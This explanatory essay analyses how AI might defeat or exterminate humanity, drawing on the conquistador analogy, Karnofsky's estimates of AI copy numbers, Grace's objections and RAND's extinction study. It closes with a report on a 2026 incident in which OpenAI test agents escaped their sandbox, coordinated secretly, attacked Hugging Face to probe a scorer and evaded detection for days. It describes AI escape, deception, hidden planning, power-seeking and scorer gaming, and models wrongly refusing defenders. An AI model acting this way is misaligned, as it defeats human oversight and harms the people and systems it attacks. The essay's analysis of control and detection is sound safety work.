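|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, from 1519 | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons | The Aztec Empire, with several million people | Took the capital in 1521 |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 soldiers | The Inca Empire, which was larger still | Spanish control complete by 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, from 1506 | Usually about 1,000 European soldiers | Wealthier states around the Indian Ocean | Controlled strategic ports by 1513 |

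Kokotajlo thinks technology is only part of the explanation. Steel armour, horses and gunpowder helped, but armoured men could still die and powder ran out. In several battles, Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left. He concludes that the conquistadors also had better strategy and diplomacy, probably because they had experience of conquering unfamiliar peoples, while their opponents had no experience of resisting such invaders.

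In a talk later that year, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described conquest as a process of persuading people to obey. The conqueror defeats or wins over one rival and gains allies for the next battle, so a tiny force can grow without facing all its opponents at once. If each success enlarges the army by some proportion, its starting size matters more for how long the conquest takes than for whether it succeeds. An AI could gain power the same way by advising one group of people in its struggle with another, and gradually become the real ruler.

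Kokotajlo is not a historian, and he first worked from encyclopedia articles. He says he later read three long history books and found his original claims correct. His choice of cases is also fairer than it may look, because after thinking of Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted a third such conqueror in the same period and then found Afonso. But he acknowledged at the talk that perhaps a dozen other parties wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

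### Local allies and divided rulers

Historians largely agree with Kokotajlo about the importance of allies. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo says the conquest would have been impossible without allies. The most important were the people of Tlaxcala, who had held out against the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcalans first fought the Spanish, then gave them food, shelter, knowledge of the country and tens of thousands of experienced warriors.

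By the final assault on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, according to Kokotajlo. The defenders had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors. Because the two armies may have been about the same size, the battle is poor evidence that skill can overcome huge odds, though it is much better evidence that a few hundred outsiders can recruit an army from the other side's enemies.

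Tlaxcala's leaders had their own reasons to join. Carballo explains that a powerful city in the region normally taxed its subjects and left their politics and religion alone. Spain's allies expected the same from Spain, but it wanted direct control. Tlaxcala kept some autonomy for the rest of the century, but Spain came to dominate the whole region. A government or company that used a powerful AI against its rivals could make the same mistake if it assumed the AI's aims were like those of its past partners.

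Division also limited what the Aztec ruler Moctezuma could do with his army. *Burying the White Gods* (Townsend, 2003) rejects the old story that he thought the Spaniards were gods. He had kept watch on the coast since 1517 and received constant reports on the invaders' march. He could perhaps have overwhelmed them near his capital with his larger army, but the Spaniards usually won on open ground, and his losses would have been enormous. His subjects accepted Aztec rule in exchange for peace, so a long and bloody battle beside the city might have started a general revolt.

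The invaders were divided too. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent a force under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés, who defeated it and recruited the survivors. Kokotajlo infers that competing AIs might conquer people even while fighting each other. This weakens the hope that rivalry between AIs will protect humanity, though Cortés needed luck and speed to defeat Narváez.

### How much disease explains

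Some scholars consider disease the most important cause of the conquest. *Emergence of epidemic diseases* calls smallpox "the pivotal factor" in the Aztec defeat. Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues (2002), in *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico*, put the death toll of the first epidemic at 5 to 8 million people. According to *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*, smallpox arrived with Narváez's force, reached Tenochtitlan within five months and killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac. The disease also entered the Inca Empire before Pizarro did.

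Historians disagree about how severe that first epidemic was. Francis Brooks argued that it was mild, and McCaa (1994), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, challenged him. Townsend notes that smallpox also weakened the Spaniards' native allies, so it may not have decided the war. The epidemic had not yet begun when Cortés entered Tenochtitlan in November 1519, so it cannot explain how he got in, but it may well have helped him take the city in 1521.

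Kokotajlo first responded to this criticism by limiting his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but dropped that limit after further reading. He relies on the example of Afonso, because neither plague nor civil war contributed to the Portuguese success. But Afonso took ports and never tried to conquer whole empires. StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion* discusses a book by the political scientist Jason Sharman, who argues that between 1500 and 1800 Europeans built large land empires only in the Americas, where disease mattered more than military superiority. In Africa and Asia they mostly held small places on the coast. New York Journal of Books' *Empires of the Weak* quotes Sharman as saying that they "deferred to the authority of the Asian empires."

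Afonso's case is therefore good evidence that a small force can gain valuable footholds against opponents with similar technology, but weak evidence that it can overpower them. Kokotajlo's original caveat seems right for the second claim, though it may not be very reassuring, since an AI could wait for a war or a pandemic, or help to cause one.

### Ships, weapons and the society behind them

A reader of Understanding AI objected to comparing AI with European invaders for a different reason, arguing that the Europeans' main advantage, apart from disease, was the modern weapons they brought with them. Without their tools, the reader argued, they would have needed decades to make guns in America. On this view, the conquest shows the power of an industrial base on another continent more than the power of a few clever people.

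Townsend strongly supports this objection. She argues that Spanish technology, in which she includes ships, navigation and printing, made the eventual outcome inevitable. When the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520, between 400 and 600 of his men died. But seven ships arrived that year and three more early the next, bringing soldiers, horses and supplies. In April 1521 Cortés counted 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, and about 700 foot soldiers. He had lost about as many men as he first landed with, yet his force was larger than at the start.

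The ships also helped Cortés keep his allies. After a later defeat, in which the Aztecs captured and sacrificed forty Spaniards, many of the allies left. In his account, they came back after another ship brought powder and crossbows. Fear mattered as well, as the Spaniards had burned more than ten of Tlaxcala's villages before it made peace.

This counts against Kokotajlo's claim that the conquerors more or less succeeded without support from home, and it weakens his thought experiment about the 500 local warriors. The warriors would have had no way to replace dead horses or spent powder, so their likely failure doesn't show that Cortés won through superior cunning. Some of the evidence for his cunning is also doubtful. Cortés claimed that he seized Moctezuma within about a week of reaching the capital and ruled through him for months, but Townsend thinks the arrest came only in April 1520,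 when Narváez landed. Cortés had a motive to exaggerate, because he had disobeyed his superiors and needed to persuade the king of Spain that Moctezuma had submitted lawfully.

The Aztecs learned quickly, but not quickly enough to avoid defeat. They made longer spears against horsemen and steered their canoes in zigzags to avoid gunfire. When they captured a cannon, they had neither the ammunition nor the training to fire it, so they sank it in the lake.

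### What a rogue AI would have instead

The most important difference between the two cases is that a rogue AI would have no separate society to supply it, which favours people. Its chips, electricity and repairs would come from the people it was fighting, unless it had already built or taken its own supply. It could perhaps make up for small numbers by copying itself, but the copies would need computers too.

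Humans and an advanced AI would know more about each other than the Aztecs and the Spanish did. Moctezuma's advisers searched their libraries for records of the strangers and found nothing useful, whereas people build AI systems, can test them before release, and have years of warning that one might turn hostile. But Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he landed, while an AI would start with much of what humanity has written about itself, including its quarrels.

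An invader that depends on its enemy can still be dangerous. While the Spaniards lived in Tenochtitlan, they relied on its inhabitants for every meal. When the inhabitants stopped feeding them, the horses began to eat the straw mats on the floors. By then Cortés had hostages, allies elsewhere, and horsemen who could raid villages for food. The Aztecs would probably have done better to cut off supplies in the first week, before Cortés had added Narváez's army to his own.

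## Two scenarios of conflict: defeat by numbers and extinction by weapons

Cortés needed local allies because he landed with only about 500 men. A rogue AI might not be short of numbers for long, since it could run another copy of itself on each suitable computer it gained. In his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could overpower humanity by outnumbering it. In 2025, three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether an AI could go further and kill every person on Earth, and found that this would be very hard.

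### How many copies the hardware could run

Karnofsky asks what would happen if AI systems worked together against people, leaving aside why they would turn on us. He defines "defeat" as AI systems killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. Bostrom and others imagine an AI with superhuman skill at hacking, manipulation and invention. Karnofsky takes that danger seriously but thinks the argument holds without such skill. He assumes AI systems that can do roughly what a person can do when working remotely from a computer.

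Karnofsky bases his numbers on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report estimates both amounts, partly by comparison with the human brain. Karnofsky adapts its figures to a case in which human-level AI arrives around 2036. He assumes that training takes 10^30 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs) and running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second.

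Let C be the computing used in training, r the computing that one copy uses per second, and T the number of seconds in a year. The same amount of computing could then run

N = C / (r × T) = 10^30 / (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 320 million

copies for a year each. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population.

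A reader objected that a developer might spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left to run the copies. Karnofsky replied that investors who had paid for a speculative project would pay at least as much again once it had worked, and that computing keeps getting cheaper. This seems right for any AI that can earn money. Another reader raised the harder problem that an AI might have to keep retraining itself to stay useful, which would leave less computing for copies.

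The answer also depends heavily on r. Cotra's central estimate for running a copy was about ten times Karnofsky's figure, which would cut the population to 32 million. A higher training cost would delay human-level AI but increase the population, because a developer that could afford the training would own enough hardware to run more copies.

### Counting again with 2025 hardware

A newer estimate starts from actual chips. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day in autumn 2025. It then gives two very different estimates of how many tokens make up a person's working day.

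People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. If a GPT-5 token is equivalent to a human one, OpenAI had the equivalent of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens to finish a task from METR's tests that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour working day would take GPT-5 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI had the equivalent of 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combines the two methods to estimate 7 million, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

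Karnofsky's method gives a lower figure for the same hardware. OpenAI was using about 10^25 FLOP a day to run its models. If each copy needed 10^14 FLOP per second, that would be enough to run about 1.2 million copies continuously. If each needed 10^15, a common estimate for the human brain, it would be enough for only about 100,000.

The estimate of 7 million workers was based on OpenAI having computing power equal to 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and using 44 percent of it to run models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that the total had grown to 1.7 million by the end of 2025, from 386,000 a year earlier. If the share used to run models stayed the same, the workforce would have been about 11 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI then used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power. If everyone else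 had used their chips as OpenAI did, the world total would have been roughly 70 to 110 million workers.

| Estimate | Hardware | Human-equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Enough to train the first human-level AI, around 2036 | About 320 million |
| Epoch AI, from tokens | OpenAI's chips for running models, autumn 2025 | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |
| Epoch AI, from the human brain | The same | About 100,000 |
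| Extrapolation from Epoch AI's token estimate | All AI chips in the world, end of 2025 | 70 to 110 million |

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold each year. At that rate, the world's chips would support Karnofsky's 320 million workers around the end of 2026, and OpenAI's chips alone would do so late in 2028, both well before 2036.

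These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. For example, the same Epoch AI article estimates that the newest Nvidia chips, about 40 percent of world supply at the end of 2025, could produce 20 billion tokens a second when requests are short but only 500 million when they are very long, as an agent's often are. At GPT-5's rate of tokens per working day, that is equivalent to between 5 million and 2 billion workers.

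Other forecasts are of a similar size. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, quoted in *Counting AGIs*, forecast perhaps 100 million human-equivalents soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company would be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 percent of its computing power.

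Karnofsky's calculation therefore holds up well as a claim about hardware, but it doesn't establish that the copies would be human-level. Epoch AI counts workers only for the tasks that AI can already do, and seven million workers with the same gaps in their abilities can't cover for one another. A model without those gaps might also need far more computing per copy than GPT-5 did.

### From copies to physical force

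The rest of the scenario describes how a large population of AI systems could become an army. The company that owns the first copies uses them to earn money and to find ways of running more copies on each chip. It spends the money on more chips, and the population may grow into the billions. Businesses and governments use AI systems throughout the economy, and may eventually have them operate robots, vehicles and military drones. The AI systems mostly behave well during this period. People catch a few of them causing trouble but keep using AI.

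At this stage people could still win by attacking or switching off the few sites that hold most of the servers. The AI systems therefore need what Karnofsky calls a "headquarters", property where they can run servers and build equipment without anyone shutting them down. He suggests they could recruit human allies by deception, threats or sincere promises, and have those allies buy the property. They might instead deceive a company about what its servers are doing, or make a deal with a government.

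Once the headquarters was established, the AI systems there would gather weapons and helpers until governments hesitated to attack them, as they do with many small countries today. In an open conflict, AI systems elsewhere would join their side. People could switch off the ones they caught, but they would lose those systems' labour, while the headquarters would still have the labour of its own systems.

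Karnofsky also considers a world that deliberately runs very few human-level AIs. He thinks this might be no safer, because there would be plenty of spare computers and little competition for them. He borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped AI could rent some of these computers through human helpers, earn money and multiply.

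The headquarters is the weakest part of the scenario. Karnofsky lists many ways to get one but doesn't show that any would work, and he admits this part is speculative. Lee's point about factories also applies, since a site that makes heavy weapons needs permits, deliveries and staff. But a site that only houses servers looks like any other data centre, and its legal owner would be a person or a company. In the version with AI throughout the economy, people would already have built the robots and drones for their own purposes.

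### Bodies, warnings and rivals

Karnofsky uses a thought experiment to answer the common objection that software has no body. He imagines another planet, inhabited by skilled people almost as numerous as we are, who are trying to destroy our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we would worry about them even though they could never land. They could pay or deceive people and take over machines remotely.

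The number of such machines is growing. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, another RAND paper (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), warns that a single software update could put millions of robots, including drones and self-driving vehicles, under the control of an AI-enabled attacker. It describes a scenario in which hijacked machines attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, setting fire to fuel tanks and blocking the roads and railways that emergency crews need. If robots had also taken over much of the repair work, too few trained people might be left to restore services.

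This is a good answer to the claim that AI could do no physical harm, but it does little to show that AI could replace people. A hijacked delivery van can block a road but can't repair a power station. Vermeer and colleagues are most concerned about robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and powerful onboard computers. They recommend building specialised robots where possible, requiring a set level of security, and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities.

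Warning signs might give people time to act. Karnofsky expects some, but he points out that civil wars and revolutions have them too, and people can still go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. One reader replied that people who saw an AI takeover coming would also start fighting quickly, and that nearly all of them would want the same outcome, unlike the two sides in a civil war. The reader conceded that humanity has a mixed record of cooperating on global problems.

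According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, concluded that current systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Developers can test for most of these abilities, so people could get a warning before any attack, but an AI that is good at hiding its actions may also hide that ability from the tests. There have already been some warnings, since Axios also reports that AI agents have recently acted maliciously on their own.

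Rivalry between AI systems might also protect people. Karnofsky thinks it would not help if the systems shared an interest in removing humans and were willing to cooperate, because the contest would then be between all AI and all humanity. A reader asked why the systems would cooperate, arguing that if each pursued its own goal relentlessly, even a small difference between their goals might set them against one another and cause a delay that people could use. Karnofsky replied that he had no clear answer, but that systems from very similar training might well have more in common with one another than with people.

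Control of the hardware is spread out. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so no single company could have supplied most of Karnofsky's population from its own chips. But different owners can run the same model, and a flaw in a popular model would appear in all their data centres at once. Rivalry would help only if the systems had different goals as well as different owners.

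### Organised people with tools

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, questions whether intelligence brings as much power as these scenarios assume. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. He owes this far more to the knowledge, tools and institutions that other people have built up than to his own intelligence.

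An AI somewhat cleverer than any person would therefore still be far weaker than an organised society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a scientist of legendary ability. Grace writes that anyone who expects one slightly superhuman AI to invent better weapons than such a project is "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand".

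She also doubts that being clever is enough to win power from those who have it. Elephants are cleverer than gnats but do not rule them, and people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty also help, and AI systems may have none of them. If they work unpaid and their owners keep the profits, the systems may not grow richer however much they produce.

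Grace's argument works well against the scenario of a lone genius in a laboratory, but Karnofsky's scenario has hundreds of millions of AI workers. Grace accepts that many AI systems together could do what one could not, and that they would probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. She thinks the outcome depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total and how much of it serves their own goals. In her view, they probably couldn't take over the world if together they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but they probably could if they matched a million human civilisations.

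If Karnofsky's 320 million AI copies secretly spent one-thousandth of their time on their own plans, that would equal the full-time work of 320,000 people, or about three times the Manhattan Project's workforce. This work would not replace that of the project's builders and factory workers, though, and the copies would have to keep their planning out of every log that people or other software might check. People's ability to catch such small diversions therefore matters more than the exact number of copies.

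Grace's other reply, like Narayanan and Kapoor's, is that people will have AI too. In her example, an AI that made art by itself would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than one in late 2022 who used an image generator. The effort of fetching a calculator matters when buying groceries but not when making a large financial decision, and she thinks the effort of using AI may likewise not matter in big, slow projects such as scientific research.

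Grace allows that independent AI systems may keep a large advantage in situations that change quickly. A war or a cyberattack is such a situation. Karnofsky's scenario also assumes that many of the AI systems people turn to for help are on the other side. Grace thinks that doubts about AI systems' loyalty would lead employers to prefer people with simpler tools, even if they performed somewhat worse. That would slow any transfer of power, but only where employers can accept worse performance.

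Grace also applies the argument for AI risk to corporations. Corporations pursue goals that differ from the public's, seek power, and can do things that no individual can, yet most people do not expect them to end civilisation. One possible reason she suggests is that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them. Karnofsky's AI workforce would lack that safeguard, because it would have no human employees to refuse an order or call the police. Grace concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern, but she sees no case for thinking disaster overwhelmingly likely.

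### RAND's attempt to describe extinction

Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* at RAND in May 2025. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, distrusted forecasts that put a percentage on human extinction. They started instead from a hypothesis they could try to disprove, which was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. People seemed to them too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for AI to wipe out.

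The team then looked for a counterexample in nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. The collapse of civilisation did not count as extinction if anyone survived.

They found no plausible route to extinction through nuclear weapons. They considered governments giving AI a role in launch decisions, an AI deceiving the people who make those decisions, and an AI seizing control of the weapons. Even if an AI could fire all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions would miss too many people to cause extinction. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all usable farmland. Some people would probably survive and might rebuild.

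Disease was harder to dismiss. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND could not determine whether it was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger. The AI would have to find and kill them after so many workers had died that the power stations and data centres it ran on would almost certainly have stopped.

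Climate change from carbon dioxide would not cause extinction, since people could move towards the poles. But industry can also make gases that trap far more heat and stay in the air for centuries. The report calls their mass release "a true extinction threat" and says it could disprove the team's hypothesis. But somebody would have to produce the gases on an industrial scale and hide this from international monitoring, and the report says it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in that.

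The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

1. the objective of causing it;
2. control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. a way to keep running once no people are left to maintain it;
4. enough skill at persuasion and deception to get people's help and stay hidden until it had succeeded.

If any of these were missing, the attempt would fail. Vermeer still thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. He opposes halting AI development because people would give up large benefits to avoid a very uncertain disaster. He would rather cut nuclear arsenals, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases, watch for pandemics more closely and pay for research on AI safety. These measures would also help against human attackers.

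One convincing scenario would disprove the hypothesis that none exists, but three unconvincing ones cannot prove it, because there may be a fourth that nobody thought of. The team also came closer to disproving the hypothesis than the headline finding suggests, since only the nuclear scenario clearly failed.

### What 99.99 percent lethality leaves

The obstacle in each case is the last small fraction of humanity. If a disaster reaches a share q of the population P and kills a share d of those it reaches, the number of survivors is

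S = P × (1 − q × d)

Scientific American gives the example of a disease that kills 99.99 percent of people. If it reached all 8 billion people, 800,000 would survive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

| Share of all people killed | Survivors out of 8 billion |
|---|---|
| 99 percent | 80 million |
| 99.9 percent | 8 million |
| 99.99 percent | 800,000 |
| 99.9999 percent | 8,000 |

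The formula also shows why isolation protects people so well. If 1 percent of people are never exposed to the disease, 80 million survive however deadly it is. This is why the RAND team strongly emphasized an AI's ability to carry on after the first attack.

Whether humanity would recover depends on more than the number of survivors. *Extinction of the human species* states that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment people live in and leave the rest unable to support themselves or reproduce. Survivors scattered in small groups might never find one another. The RAND report adds that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, and that an attacker could combine several methods so that none had to be nearly perfect. The Sociable quotes the report as calling this combination the realistic choice for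 a capable enemy.

### Defeat first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on threats to human survival, thinks the RAND team examined the wrong sequence of events. People who seize power rarely kill all their subjects. Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' 9 million people, roughly 0.01 percent, and the country surrendered. The Observatory argues that an AI could take power in the same way first, and could then use unlimited time and any method to cause extinction.

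Rotterdam is a weaker precedent than the percentage makes it seem. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could occupy their cities, while an AI would need something else to make its threats believable and keep people obedient. The occupation also ended after five years, partly because undefeated countries could still fight Germany. If an AI controlled every country, nobody outside could rescue them, which strengthens the Observatory's point about time.

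The Observatory also objects that the RAND team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods, and that an AI could hire people, or trick them, to do work the team expected to require robots. Both criticisms are fair. Calling the report's conclusion vastly overconfident for leaving out loss of control is less fair, because the team set out to study only extinction. For the same reason, the conclusion offers no reassurance about defeat.

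Karnofsky's scenario asks much less of an AI than RAND's four conditions do:

| | To exterminate humanity (RAND) | To defeat it (Karnofsky) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Human extinction | Any goal that power over people would serve |
| Physical control | Systems that can kill people everywhere | A few defended sites, human allies and enough weapons |
| Human maintainers | It must manage without them | It can keep them working |
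| Secrecy | Until the means of killing everyone are in place | Until an attack on it would cost too much |

The most important difference between the two scenarios is probably what happens to the people who maintain the AI systems. As long as AI systems need people to run power stations and make chips, killing everyone would also destroy the AI systems. An AI would therefore have a strong reason to keep people alive, but no reason to leave them in charge. It could keep the workers it needed while it built machines to replace them, and people would lose this protection once the machines were ready.

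Humanity is hard to exterminate because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across every continent, but it could still be defeated. A remote village with its own food supply might keep the species alive, but it could not stop an AI from taking over a government or a power grid. To avoid defeat, people must notice the danger, agree on a response and still be able to cut off the machines. Those abilities belong to a fairly small number of companies, governments and armed forces, and humanity could lose them while nearly all of its 8 billion people were still alive.

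## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: how people found and stopped the agents

In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of hundreds of AI agents while testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. People at both companies eventually stopped them, but OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack had ended.

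### What the agents did

The test, called ExploitGym, asks a model to exploit a weakness in software and prove it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data, the flag. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that it ran the test in sandboxes without internet access. It left out some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and an internal research model that the company had trained to be highly persistent.

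Some of the tasks were probably impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up. They found ways to contact each other and reach the internet, and began looking for a way to cheat.

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents running the test sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some of the findings are approximate because the researchers had too much material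 to read themselves and relied heavily on AI agents that often made mistakes.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents took credentials from Hugging Face, ran their own commands on its servers and downloaded private data. They went from having access to one machine to having administrator-level access to several server clusters in less than 13 hours.

The agents did little damage considering how much access they had. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's finding that they reached only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped investigate the attack for Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

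Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Most of them already had the right flag, but they expected the scorer to also check whether they had obtained it honestly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

### The response day by day

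Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The time of the last action against Hugging Face comes from the company's reconstruction, which noze summarises in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What people did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
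| 27 June | OpenAI responders traced an alert to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that they need not stop the test |
| 5 to 7 July | After agents overloaded an internal software service, OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and restarted its tests |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cut off network access, and the agents' last recorded action there came at 14:14 UTC |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing which model was behind it |
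| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI received a new alert at 12:03 UTC and began stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI made its role public |
| 23 to 29 July | OpenAI reported the research model's whole family shut down by the 23rd, then found and shut down one more version on the 29th |

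OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The leaders who handled the outage in early July did not understand how important the message board was, although another team had seen an agent using it in May. They repaired the weaknesses they had found, and the rebuild happened to wipe the board. Agents created a new one the day after testing resumed.

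### Six steps of control

To bring a harmful AI system under control, people may have to take six steps:

1. notice that something is wrong;
2. attribute it, by establishing who or what is responsible;
3. locate every machine on which the system is running or has left a foothold;
4. decide what to do;
5. stop the system;
6. check that it has stopped.

People can prevent a particular harm only if they finish the first five steps before the system can cause it:

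t(notice) + t(attribute) + t(locate) + t(decide) + t(stop) < t(harm)

Defenders can sometimes block AI agents without knowing whose they are. Hugging Face did this, but too slowly to keep the agents out of its clusters. The agents' last action came about 58 hours after the first leak of data from its servers, more than four times as long as they had needed to gain administrator-level access.

Hugging Face noticed the attack with the help of a language model, which sorted through the company's security data and connected the signals that revealed the break-in (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). According to noze, several of the company's security tools had picked up something, but nobody put the signals together while the attack was under way. The attack also happened largely over a weekend, and the company has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone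 within minutes on any day.

OpenAI took much longer. The agents had regained internet access on 8 July, 11 days before the alert that led the company to stop them. Even that alert came from a new attack on OpenAI's own systems, not the one on Hugging Face.

OpenAI could probably have noticed sooner. It already had monitors that read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but had not used them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, which suggests that people had the means to notice in time. However, OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this incident, so they may do less well on an unfamiliar one. They also depend on agents writing down what they are really doing.

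Hugging Face noticed its intruders within days and told the public three days after they had gone, but people can take far longer to notice an intrusion that causes no obvious disruption. Unauthorised access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, took place in June 2026 but was discovered only in August, and the government received a report in September. When discovery takes that long, being able to switch a system off quickly makes little difference.

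Identifying the source of the attack took nine days from the first break-in at Hugging Face and depended partly on luck. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes how it happened in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. While investigating the attack on its own systems, OpenAI found some Hugging Face credentials and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, because its attacker had used them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. On 17 July the two companies had been in touch about the attack without realising that each had part of the answer.

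Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying he strongly believes that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Schneier asks why OpenAI should not face criminal charges anyway, and suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. A government that wanted to retaliate on 16 July would have known that the attacker was an AI agent, but not whose agent it was. Attribution is also a problem in simulated AI crises.

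OpenAI found the agents quickly once it looked for them, because they were running on its own servers. It traced the alert of 19 July to ExploitGym within hours. Hugging Face had to search a record of more than 17,000 events to find out where the outside intruders had been. It used AI agents to analyse the record in hours, which would usually have taken days.

That is good evidence for the view of Lee, Grace, and Narayanan and Kapoor that people will use AI of their own against a hostile AI. But the first models Hugging Face tried refused to help, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. The defenders could in principle use the strongest commercial models, but those models did not help them when they needed it.

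The most damaging decision came on 27 June. Responders had noticed, attributed and located the agents' activity, and the on-call staff had the power to stop the test but saw no need to. If they had stopped it and investigated properly, the attack two weeks later might never have happened.

On 19 July OpenAI took about five and a half hours to investigate the alert and begin stopping the agents. In that time the agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read hundreds of stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. One agent solved its task three minutes before responders began to stop the test. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A pause within 30 minutes on 19 July would have come before the agents reached the secrets.

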